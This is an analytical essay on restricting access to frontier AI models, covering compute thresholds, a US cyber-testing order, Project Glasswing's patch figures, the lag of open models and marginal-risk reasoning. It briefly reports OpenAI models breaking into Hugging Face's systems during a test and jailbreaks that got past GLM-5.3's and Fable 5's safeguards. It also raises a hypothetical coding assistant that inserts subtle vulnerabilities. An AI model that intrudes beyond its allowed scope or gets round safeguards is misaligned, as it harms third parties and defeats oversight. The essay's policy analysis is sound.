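The threshold is based on the well-supported assumption that more compute generally makes a model more capable. It doesn't depend on a particular ability appearing at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the early research gives no reason to think one does. GPT-3 used about a thirtieth of that amount and the largest PaLM model about a quarter, so every jump on the benchmark graphs of 2022 occurred below the threshold.

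Under the law, a developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing that risk after considering benchmarks, training data, the number of users and other factors. The Commission may also act on a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

A compute threshold is a poor way to detect abilities that come from later changes. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Reinforcement learning on the scale of Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria experiment would probably fall well below that, and a new way of prompting may need no training compute. The original developer must still assess risks after release, but can easily overlook what others do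 with the model.

One advantage of the compute rule over a list of abilities is that a developer can calculate the total compute before training starts, without knowing which abilities might be dangerous. This makes the rule useful for deciding which models deserve careful study.

### The voluntary US framework

The United States based its threshold on cyber ability. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs several agencies to develop classified tests of models' cybersecurity abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". The order sets no compute threshold, so a small model could qualify if it scored high enough on the tests.

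In practice, the process starts when a developer asks officials whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help officials choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using this framework to require a licence or approval for new models. It sets no schedule for repeating tests and no increase in compute that would require a new test.

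Like the companies' thresholds, the framework applies regardless of how an ability arose, but it covers only cybersecurity, so a model with an unexpected ability in biology could pass unnoticed. Thirty days is also short if testers have to find good prompts and build suitable tools, and attackers will have much longer after a public release. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train for them but prevents outside researchers from judging whether the threshold is sensible.

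The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the framework as voluntary in form but says it creates a substantial government system for reviewing models before release. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design it. GPT-5.6's restricted launch fell within that period, so the government was approving customers before the deadline for defining a covered model. The Decoder took the approval of individual customers as a sign that the voluntary element was limited.

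The government also kept its other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, it suspended foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models. A developer can decline the voluntary review, but the government can still issue a compulsory order after release. Cooperating doesn't prevent such an order either, since US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

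## What restricting access achieves and costs

A developer that restricts a model because it can attack software is mainly trying to gain time. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview so that defenders could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. The value of that time depends on how much gets repaired and how soon someone else publishes a comparable model. Seven months of results on both are now available, and they are relevant to any such restriction, whether or not the ability was a surprise.

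### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found, by their own count, more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their software in the first month. Anthropic gives few details and no total for how many of these the partners fixed, but they appear to have fixed many. Mozilla repaired the 271 it found in Firefox, and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

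The record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. It sends some findings to one of six outside security firms, which try to reproduce the flaw and judge its severity. It sends others straight to the maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after the software. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which include flaws found by its other models.

| Stage | 22 May, high and critical only | 2 November, all severities |
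|---|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked, nearly all by outside firms | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Judged to be real flaws | 1,587 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the reported flaws in May and 12% in November. The two figures cover different severities, so they don't show that patching slowed down, but they don't show that it caught up either. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic had claimed 421 fixes by early September, and its count rose by roughly 100 a month over the next two months. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the flaws already reported, though they may reasonably leave some of the minor ones unfixed.

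The security company VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and Poireault (2026) repeated that number in the trade press in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The 217 are the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 comes from Anthropic's summary of the whole programme. Outsiders can't fully reconcile the two figures. VulnCheck had already complained in September that the published entries did not add up to 421. By either figure, most of the reported flaws remain unpatched.

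Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94% includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer won't fix. The firms look at the findings that seem most serious first, so the rate may be lower for the rest. In May the reviewers agreed with the model's rating of high or critical severity for only 62% of the flaws they checked. Maintainers received 3,225 of the 5,087 reports with no outside check. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service, accepted six as low-severity flaws and had nine left to assess.

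In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Some secrecy is unavoidable while flaws are unpatched, but it makes the most impressive number, the partners' 10,000, the hardest for outsiders to check.

VulnCheck linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. This is weak evidence about whether the flaws were useful to attackers, who would leave them alone if they were useless but also if defenders had repaired them in time.

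A publicly available model may have led to more repairs than the restricted model did in open-source software. Anthropic says companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributes that speed mostly to the companies fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers. Those flaws may have been easier or less serious. Still, the comparison suggests that defenders lack people to check and repair code more than they lack access to the strongest model. Anthropic seems to agree. The Next Web (2026) reports that in August the company put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security.

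A patch also doesn't protect users until they install it. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before the updated browser reaches users, and an attacker can study a fix to identify the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. A restriction therefore has to last long enough for developers to find and repair a flaw and for users to install the repair.

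### How long the lead lasts

Withholding a model achieves little once attackers can download an equally capable one. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones, on average, between January and May 2026. The lag for each day is the time since the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model, as scored on Epoch's Capabilities Index.

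The measured lag depends on what "clearly better" means. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so on scores alone Kimi was at least five months behind. But the scores are uncertain, and Epoch treats an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. If Epoch instead required a higher score, the average lag would be six months.

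That index covers general ability. To measure hacking ability, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and ran them through simulated attacks on networks. It then compared each open model's release date with that of a closed model that did about as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched February's Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only November's Opus 4.5 in the simulated attacks. AISI trusts the simulation result less because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

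These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models, so the real gap may be larger. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, adds that standardised tests run models in very simple set-ups rather than with the coding tools they trained with.

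A developer also can't use the average lag to predict when others will match an unusual jump. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They had not done so as of July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, gained full control in none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 did complete the 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete, but only once in ten attempts.

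The position had changed by September, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They are Anthropic researchers writing about a competitor's model, but Epoch's Firefox test of the same model supports them. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models. GLM-5.3's weights were already open when CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, so Mythos Preview's lead over open models in writing exploits lasted less than five and a half months. Cheng and colleagues had expected such models to become widely available in 6 to 12 months.

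The lead over other closed models was much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 had safeguards and stayed on OpenAI's servers, so it was less useful to an attacker than a downloaded model. But one company can't keep an ability rare by restricting its own model if another company is about to sell something similar.

Open models can also be cheap to run. One attempt at a simulated network attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the prices AISI used. DeepSeek's model is weaker, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

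### Theft and internal use

Restricting which customers can use a model leaves two other routes to harm. In the first, someone gets the model without permission. If an approved user leaks a password, the developer can cancel it, but only if it notices the leak. If someone steals the weights, the thief gains the access that an open release would give everyone.

Every new approved organisation makes a leak more likely. Suppose each has an independent 0.5% chance per year (an invented figure) of letting its access fall into the wrong hands. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 22%, and with 200 it is 63%. Project Glasswing grew by about that much, starting with about 50 partners and later adding around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to a summary in Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Adding hospitals and water companies makes the defence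 fairer and broader, but it also gives the developer more organisations to monitor.

The second route is harm that begins inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI test, and Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Limiting who may buy access has no effect on this kind of harm. Anthropic also said in November, when employees' worries about unreleased models became public, that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

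Internal use may be riskier than public release in some respects. Staff may use a new model before the safeguards for customers exist, and may give it access to code and computers that no customer could reach. Anthropic's employees had an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced the model. A company that responds to a dangerous ability only by cancelling the release keeps the risks of internal use and loses the outside users who might have noticed a problem. Isolation, monitoring and limits on what the model may do address these risks directly, and the company needs them from the first day of internal use.

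### The costs of choosing who gets access

Restricting access most directly harms the defenders who don't get it. The partners Anthropic (2026) named at the launch of Project Glasswing were ten large American companies and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. This choice made some sense, because repairing a flaw in Windows or Chrome protects everyone who uses them. But those repairs don't fix the software a small company writes for itself, and such a company couldn't use the model on its own code.

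A company that chooses its users on security grounds can hardly avoid giving some of them a commercial advantage. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The bank's competitors outside the programme had no such help, though they may have faced the same criminals.

Anthropic has reduced this drawback without widening access to the model. It scans open-source projects when their maintainers ask, lets approved security professionals use its public models with some safeguards removed, and shares the tools its partners used. These measures help, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

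Restricting access also reduces outside testing. Governments and a few academics examined Mythos Preview, and their results are among the best evidence about it. Most researchers could not, so critics such as Fort had to test other models on the flaws Anthropic had chosen to publish. Nobody outside could use the same model to search a whole project again and measure how often it raised false alarms. Outsiders who doubted Anthropic's claims and those who believed them both relied on results Anthropic had selected.

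Early confidentiality terms made this worse. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that the partners' agreements at first limited what they could say about their findings. Anthropic said the partners had asked for this protection, and in May it changed the terms to let them share important information with other companies, governments and the public. If one partner finds a flaw in software that thousands of organisations use, keeping it secret for a month can do more harm than good.

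Finally, the people who choose the users gain power. A government can favour domestic companies or its own agencies, and a company can favour its customers or shut out its critics. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has done either, but vetted access offers outsiders little protection if a company does, because they usually can't see who applied, who was refused and why. Altman's complaint about the government choosing OpenAI's customers applies equally when companies choose the users. Published criteria and a way to appeal would reduce this problem without weakening security much.

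### Marginal risk

Whether these costs are worth paying depends on marginal risk. Let $H$ be the expected harm from some kind of misuse. Then

$$\text{marginal risk} = H_{\text{with release}} - H_{\text{without release}},$$

where both terms include everything that people can already do with other tools. Suppose that attackers break into 100 small companies a year with existing tools and would break into 130 if a new model were public. The marginal risk of releasing it is 30 break-ins a year, not 130. If someone else then publishes an equally good model, there will be 130 break-ins whatever the first developer does, and its marginal risk falls to zero. Withholding the model for the five months before that would have prevented about 12 break-ins, minus any that defenders could have stopped if they had had the model themselves.

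The best-known method for assessing this comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wanted claims about the danger of open weights to rest on a comparison, and set out six steps:

1. Describe the threat: who would misuse the model, and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
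4. Give evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
5. Assess how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, and found that most did not show how much risk open models added. They knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate the search for software vulnerabilities, and they expected the same tools to help defenders. But they considered the marginal risk substantial when open image generators are used to make sexual images of people without their consent.

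The framework has held up better than the finding about cyberattacks. There is now good evidence for the fourth step. One open model has written working exploits for a major browser, and another has completed a simulated attack on a company network. This evidence comes from tests rather than counts of real attacks, and the simulated network had no active defenders, but a developer can no longer assume that open weights add little to this risk.

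Their hope for defenders has partly come true. Models help defenders find enormous numbers of flaws, but the fifth step depends on how fast people can repair them, and Glasswing's figures on repairs are discouraging. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's article that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a criminal group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. The evidence so far favours Papadatos for organisations that patch slowly, though Delangue has a better case where one repair reaches everyone automatically. None of this carries over to biology or disinformation, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests.

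Comparing each new model only with existing tools can hide how harm accumulates across releases. If ten successive models each add 30 break-ins a year, each looks acceptable next to the one before it, but together they add 300 a year. Developers and governments therefore also need a fixed baseline, such as the level of harm in a particular year.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Can the developer reverse it? | Who can examine the model? | What protection does it give? |
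|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on a public model | Yes, by tightening the filters, banning users or withdrawing the model | Anyone, within the limits of the filters | Good if the filters hold and someone watches for repeated attempts |
| Delay | Yes, until the full release | Chosen testers first, the public later | Lasts until the release or until others catch up |
| Vetted access | Yes, except for stolen weights | Approved users, on the developer's terms | Good against casual misuse, weaker against leaks |
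| Open release | No | Anyone, including the model's internals | None that lasts, though defenders can use and adapt the model freely |

Filters work better than their reputation suggests, provided that the model stays on the developer's servers. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer bans the account after five attempts, the chance falls to 5%. Attackers can open new accounts, but that takes effort and gives the developer more to notice. With open weights, the developer can't limit attempts this way. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic ran that comparison itself, and the jailbreak of Fable 5 in June shows that its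 filters can fail too.

Filters also block legitimate work, which affects security professionals most because their requests look like an attacker's. Vetted access works well for them because it gives people with a good reason a model with fewer filters, while the public gets a filtered one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed this pattern. Vetted access shuts out far fewer people than withholding a model altogether, and it lets outsiders test at least the filtered version.

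Delay is most useful when somebody has a specific job to finish in the meantime, such as repairing known flaws or building a missing filter. Without one, the developer can't tell when the delay has lasted long enough. Open release gives researchers the most, including the chance to repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. It is also the only one of the four options that a developer can't correct after a mistake, so it makes sense to try the others first when a model's ability to cause harm is still uncertain.

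## Does emergence justify restriction? The argument step by step

A restriction is easiest to defend when tests have shown what a model can do. Emergence matters more when a model has passed its tests but might still have a dangerous ability that nobody has found. The usual argument for caution about such a model goes as follows:

1. A new model may have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted.
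2. Tests before release may miss them.
3. A release is hard to undo.
4. Developers should therefore limit access until they know more.

Three papers together cover this argument. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explains why developers can predict a model's loss but not its particular abilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes what tests can miss. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to making the whole argument. Its 24 co-authors, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, say that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and that its abilities spread quickly to others.

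None of the three papers concludes that developers should withhold every new model. Ganguli and colleagues recommend five measures: more computing resources for academics, better adversarial testing, new forms of oversight, better evaluation tools and research into sudden jumps in capability. The extra computing resources would let more outsiders study large models.

### Abilities that nobody predicted

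Ganguli and colleagues compare a model's abilities to the weather, which is harder to forecast for one day than for a season. A single task accounts for a tiny part of what a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes slowly. In one of their examples, Google models wrote computer programs. The share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the models grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after hardly changing over the previous hundredfold increase in size. In their experience, such jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare.

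"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" describes an experiment in which language models read descriptions of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and predicted who would offend again. The researchers consider this an unacceptable use of a language model and chose it because the harm is so obvious. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an algorithm that scores this risk. When the prompt included race, the model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

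At 63% accuracy, the model was an unreliable predictor, but it came close to a specialised system at a task its developer had not planned for. The racial bias in its errors grew smoothly with model size from about 12 billion parameters, rather than appearing suddenly, and nobody would have known about it without testing the models on the task.

Experts have a mixed record at predicting what language models will be able to do. CSET describes forecasting competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2021 the forecasters greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests by 2022, but their forecasts the next year were much more accurate. This record, together with Claude Mythos Preview's unplanned ability to write exploits, is good evidence that a new model may have a dangerous ability that nobody predicted. But it doesn't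 show how likely that is for any particular model, and how cautious a developer should be depends on that likelihood.

### What tests before release can miss

Suppose that a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 1,000 attempts, and that testers try it 200 times. The chance that they see no success is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{200} \approx 0.82,$$

so they will miss the ability about 82% of the time. If users then make a million attempts, they can expect about 1,000 successes. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of attempts and to a much rarer ability.

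| Attempts | Chance of any success at 1 in 1,000 | Expected successes at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of any success at 1 in a million | Expected successes at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 0.2 | 0.02% | 0.0002 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3 | 0.3% | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 10 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 million | Almost 100% | 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | 1 million | Almost 100% | 1,000 |

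After 200 failures in a row, testers can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1.5%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that tests usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while people send billions of queries a day to models in use.

The calculation assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. It also assumes that all million requests are attempts at the dangerous task, that no filter or ban stops them, and that users recognise a success. If instead only one request in 10,000 concerns the task, a million requests include 100 attempts, and the expected number of successes falls from 1,000 to 0.1.

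In practice, some attempts are much more likely to work than others. Suppose one wording in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. Testers who try 200 wordings at random miss the ability about 82% of the time, but testers who pick one wording at random and repeat it 200 times miss it 99.9% of the time. Once a user finds the right wording and shares it, everyone who copies it will succeed, so a million attempts could produce far more than 1,000 successes.

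Jones and colleagues found a way to forecast such rare failures. They calculated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model nearly always refused. They then measured how the highest probability rose with the number of queries, and extended the trend. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries produces a harmful answer once in $10^6$ tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so once in $10^4$. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Under their formula, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the most dangerous of 10,000 queries would produce a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about once in 60.

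They tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In tests of forecasting the most dangerous query, they underestimated its probability 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecast is much more informative than a report that 900 tests found nothing. The method requires test queries similar to the ones users will send, and the testers must decide beforehand what counts as a harmful answer. It makes rare failures of a known kind easier to predict, but it can't find an ability nobody has thought to test for.

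More attempts would not help with that problem either. Shevlane and colleagues point out that testers can't anticipate every way a model might cause serious harm, and that a model may later gain abilities by using other models as tools. Newman and colleagues cite a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as a single agent on a test of software vulnerabilities. Testers who tried only one agent would have underestimated what the same technology could do.

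Testers do have some advantages over users. They can fine-tune a model, remove its safeguards and give it more computing time than most customers would pay for. Before any release, they also discovered that Mythos Preview could write exploits. Tests are therefore reasonably good at finding a strong ability in an area testers already worry about, but poor at finding rare successes, uses nobody has imagined and abilities that depend on tools or prompts invented later.

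### How hard a release is to undo

A developer can't recall a model's weights, even if it chose who received them. When Meta introduced its LLaMA model in February 2023, it gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted them on several websites within a week.

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but other models may already have copied some of its abilities. Anderljung and colleagues describe how Stanford researchers trained LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. The researchers later took their model, Alpaca, offline over cost and safety concerns, but the code for reproducing it stayed online. A copy made this way may be much weaker than the original, so this case doesn't show that a dangerous ability would spread as easily.

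Withdrawing a model also doesn't reverse the harm people have already done with it. If attackers attempt a task 100,000 times a day and succeed once in every 1,000 tries, they will have about 1,000 successes by the time the developer notices on the tenth day. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers keep the legal and technical means to withdraw a model quickly. They also advise against uses in which a sudden withdrawal would be dangerous. A hospital that depended on a model for urgent decisions would be an example.

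A release is therefore hard to undo when the developer publishes the weights, but less so when the developer provides access through a server and monitors how people use the model.

### The argument that abilities are foreseeable

Some critics of emergence conclude that developers have less need to guard against surprises. They reason that if the sudden jumps come from the metric, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued, then abilities grow steadily and developers can predict dangerous ones.

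Stanford HAI presented Schaeffer's paper partly as an answer to an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders warned of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities" and called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. In its announcement, Stanford HAI said that people need not worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most intellectual work. CSET reports that the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives went further, writing that the original survey of emergent abilities had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis" in Schaeffer's paper.

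Smooth growth doesn't guarantee a useful forecast, since researchers found the smooth metrics only after the jumps. Anderljung and colleagues add that a forecaster must choose among many substitutes for the real score, and that different choices give different forecasts. For example, a wrong answer in mathematics might count as nearly right because it is close to the correct number, or because the model made a single mistake, such as multiplying instead of dividing. Before a larger model exists, nobody may know which of these measures will predict its score.

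Predicting an ability also doesn't make it safe. Suppose that each new model succeeds at a certain cyberattack ten percentage points more often than the one before, starting at 10%. The sixth model's 60% success rate would be easy to predict, but criminals could still use the model for the attack. Ganguli and colleagues found that rude and disrespectful language in models' answers increased smoothly with model size, so a harmful property can grow without any jump.

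How suddenly an ability appears doesn't show how much harm someone could do with it. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition, for example, put nobody at risk, since a pocket calculator is cheaper and more reliable.

A forecast gives defenders time to prepare. If they need five months to repair their software and a reliable forecast gives them three months' notice, the developer may have to restrict the model for only two. With five months' notice, it may not have to restrict the model at all. This works only if defenders believe the forecast and act on it. Without a forecast, the restriction has to last the full five months, which is why CSET considers unpredictable advances riskier.

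### OpenAI's change of view

OpenAI uses a similar argument in *How we think about safety and alignment* to explain why its approach to releases changed. The company says it once expected AGI to arrive in a single, discontinuous step, and so treated existing systems with more caution than their abilities warranted, for example by withholding GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

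Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation", disputes this account of GPT-2. According to Fortune (2025), he praised most of OpenAI's statement but accused the company of rewriting history "in a concerning way". He argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

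There is a good case for staged release, since OpenAI used the intervals between versions of GPT-2 to look for misuse. Each stage limits the damage from a surprise, so people who expect sudden jumps can support it. People who expect steady progress can support it too, because they learn something from each stage. The two groups may disagree about how long the stages should last, but they can agree to have stages without settling the dispute over emergence.

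Calling progress "continuous" also leaves open how fast it is. If an ability grows steadily but reaches a dangerous level within three months, a developer that needs six months to learn from each system will still learn too late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) asks what OpenAI means by "continuous" and calls the company's message about the pace of development confusing. It also says that OpenAI's plan for surviving superintelligence depends on unproven assumptions.

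### Measured dangers and possible ones

A developer may restrict a model because tests have shown that it is dangerous, or because it might have a dangerous ability that tests have missed. These reasons require different evidence, and only the second depends on a claim about emergence.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of a measured danger. To assess that decision, outsiders need to know how well the model writes exploits, who could use them, and how much harm they would add to what existing tools allow, but not whether the ability appeared suddenly.

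Newman and colleagues want to use measurements of this kind to determine when a developer must refuse to release a model. They recommend setting limits with a margin of safety, because tests are imprecise. For example, if a model would be unacceptably dangerous once it completed half of a set of attacks, and testers typically underestimated the rate by 15 percentage points, a limit of 35% would allow for the error. The restriction would still depend on measurement, because a model that scored 5% would be well below the limit.

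OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly because of a possible danger, namely misuses that it could not yet anticipate. A restriction based on that concern assumes that a model can have important abilities that nobody predicted and that tests can miss them. The evidence supports both assumptions, but the three claims that people make about emergence support different precautions:

- If nobody can predict an ability, developers have to rely on tests of the finished model and on what they learn from its use.
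- If abilities can appear suddenly, a good result for the previous model says little about the next one, so developers should test more often.
- If models acquire abilities that nobody trained for, testers should look beyond the tasks that a model was built to do.

None of these claims shows that a particular model is dangerous. Jakub Pachocki's proposed limit on loss relies on the same kind of concern, but he applies it to training, where a mistaken limit does more harm because nobody can test or use a model that is never built.

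Confusing the two reasons leads to mistakes on both sides. A critic who shows that a jump came from the metric may think a restriction is no longer justified, even though it was based on a measured danger. After defenders have dealt with the measured danger, a developer may continue the restriction by pointing to dangers it might not have found. The developer then needs a new argument, because the original evidence no longer supports the restriction.

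### What a possible ability can justify

Shevlane and colleagues recommend that a developer make a model available gradually as it collects evidence that the model is safe. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why this makes sense. Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of having a serious hidden ability, and that each stage of a release would reveal such an ability 60% of the time. If the first stage reveals nothing, the chance that the ability exists falls to

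$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.4}{0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.95} \approx 2.1\%.$$

If each stage is an independent chance to find the ability, the probability falls to 0.8% after a second stage without a discovery and to 0.3% after a third. The case for caution therefore weakens as people use the model and don't find the ability. The probability would fall more slowly if similar users did similar things at every stage, so a developer should vary who gets access.

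The early stages of a staged release also limit the damage. If 1,000 users each make ten attempts at a task the model completes once in 1,000 tries, they can expect about ten successes and will almost certainly get at least one. A developer monitoring use will probably discover the ability before a million attempts have produced 1,000 successes. Staged release is much less likely to reveal extremely rare abilities. If an ability works once in a million tries, the same 10,000 attempts would have only a 1% chance of revealing it.

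Anderljung and colleagues suggest something similar when tests find no severe risk in a model but considerable uncertainty remains. The developer would restrict the transfer of its weights to high-risk parties and watch carefully for new techniques that make the model more dangerous. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, it could treat the model as safe. They recommend against any release only when tests find severe risks that safeguards can't reduce with enough confidence.

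If people discover some abilities only through wide use, a developer that withholds a model from all outside use may never learn enough to end the restriction. Anderljung and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2023 that "you have to deploy it to a million people before you discover" some of what such systems can do. The difficulty of testing is therefore a reason for caution at first and for wider access later. A developer can still learn from its own tests and from a small group of outsiders, but more slowly.

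Sometimes even a small remaining risk is too much. A 0.3% chance of a hidden ability may be acceptable for a model the developer can withdraw the same day, but not for released weights it can never recall, especially if the worst outcome is many deaths. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between benefits and harms shifted. Even then, a developer has to explain what harm it fears and why a staged release would not reveal it in time, rather than rely on a general feeling that the model might do something unexpected.

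A hidden ability could also cause harm inside the company. Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers might need to test highly capable models before their own engineers use them, for example to check whether a coding assistant can insert subtle vulnerabilities into software. A developer that stages access because a model may have unknown abilities should therefore treat use by its own staff as the first stage.

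### Whether the argument applies to every new model

The most serious objection to restricting a model because of what it might do is that every new model might do something unexpected. The same reasoning would justify restricting small improvements as well as large ones, and even old models, since someone may invent a better prompt or tool for them at any time. Anderljung and colleagues partly accept this. They propose rules for models that could have dangerous abilities, not just for those that do, and acknowledge that any definition will probably cover too many models.

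Supporters can reply that a restriction should apply only to large steps, in certain areas and for a set time. Each limit helps but has a weakness.

A limit based on the size of the step would exempt models similar to ones that people already know well. Shevlane and colleagues are most concerned about models that come close to or surpass the best existing ones and also differ from them in scale, design or abilities. Anderljung and colleagues suggest measuring a large step as a multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe, adjusted for better training methods. If that model took 10²⁶ FLOP and the permitted multiple were four, a developer could use up to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP without extra precautions, or half as much if its new methods were twice as efficient. But the Manufactoria experiment showed that a small change in post-training rewards can also produce an ability. Anderljung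 and colleagues recognise that regulators may struggle to tell trivial changes from risky ones.

A limit based on the area of use would cover subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a hidden ability could do the most harm. Most people could still use the model for most purposes. The developer has to enforce the limit in the model or its filters, because a product designed for one purpose may still give access to everything else the model can do. Ganguli and colleagues cite AI Dungeon, a fantasy game based on GPT-3, whose players found ways to make it discuss any subject. The limit also would not protect against dangers that nobody has listed, and these are part of the reason for caution.

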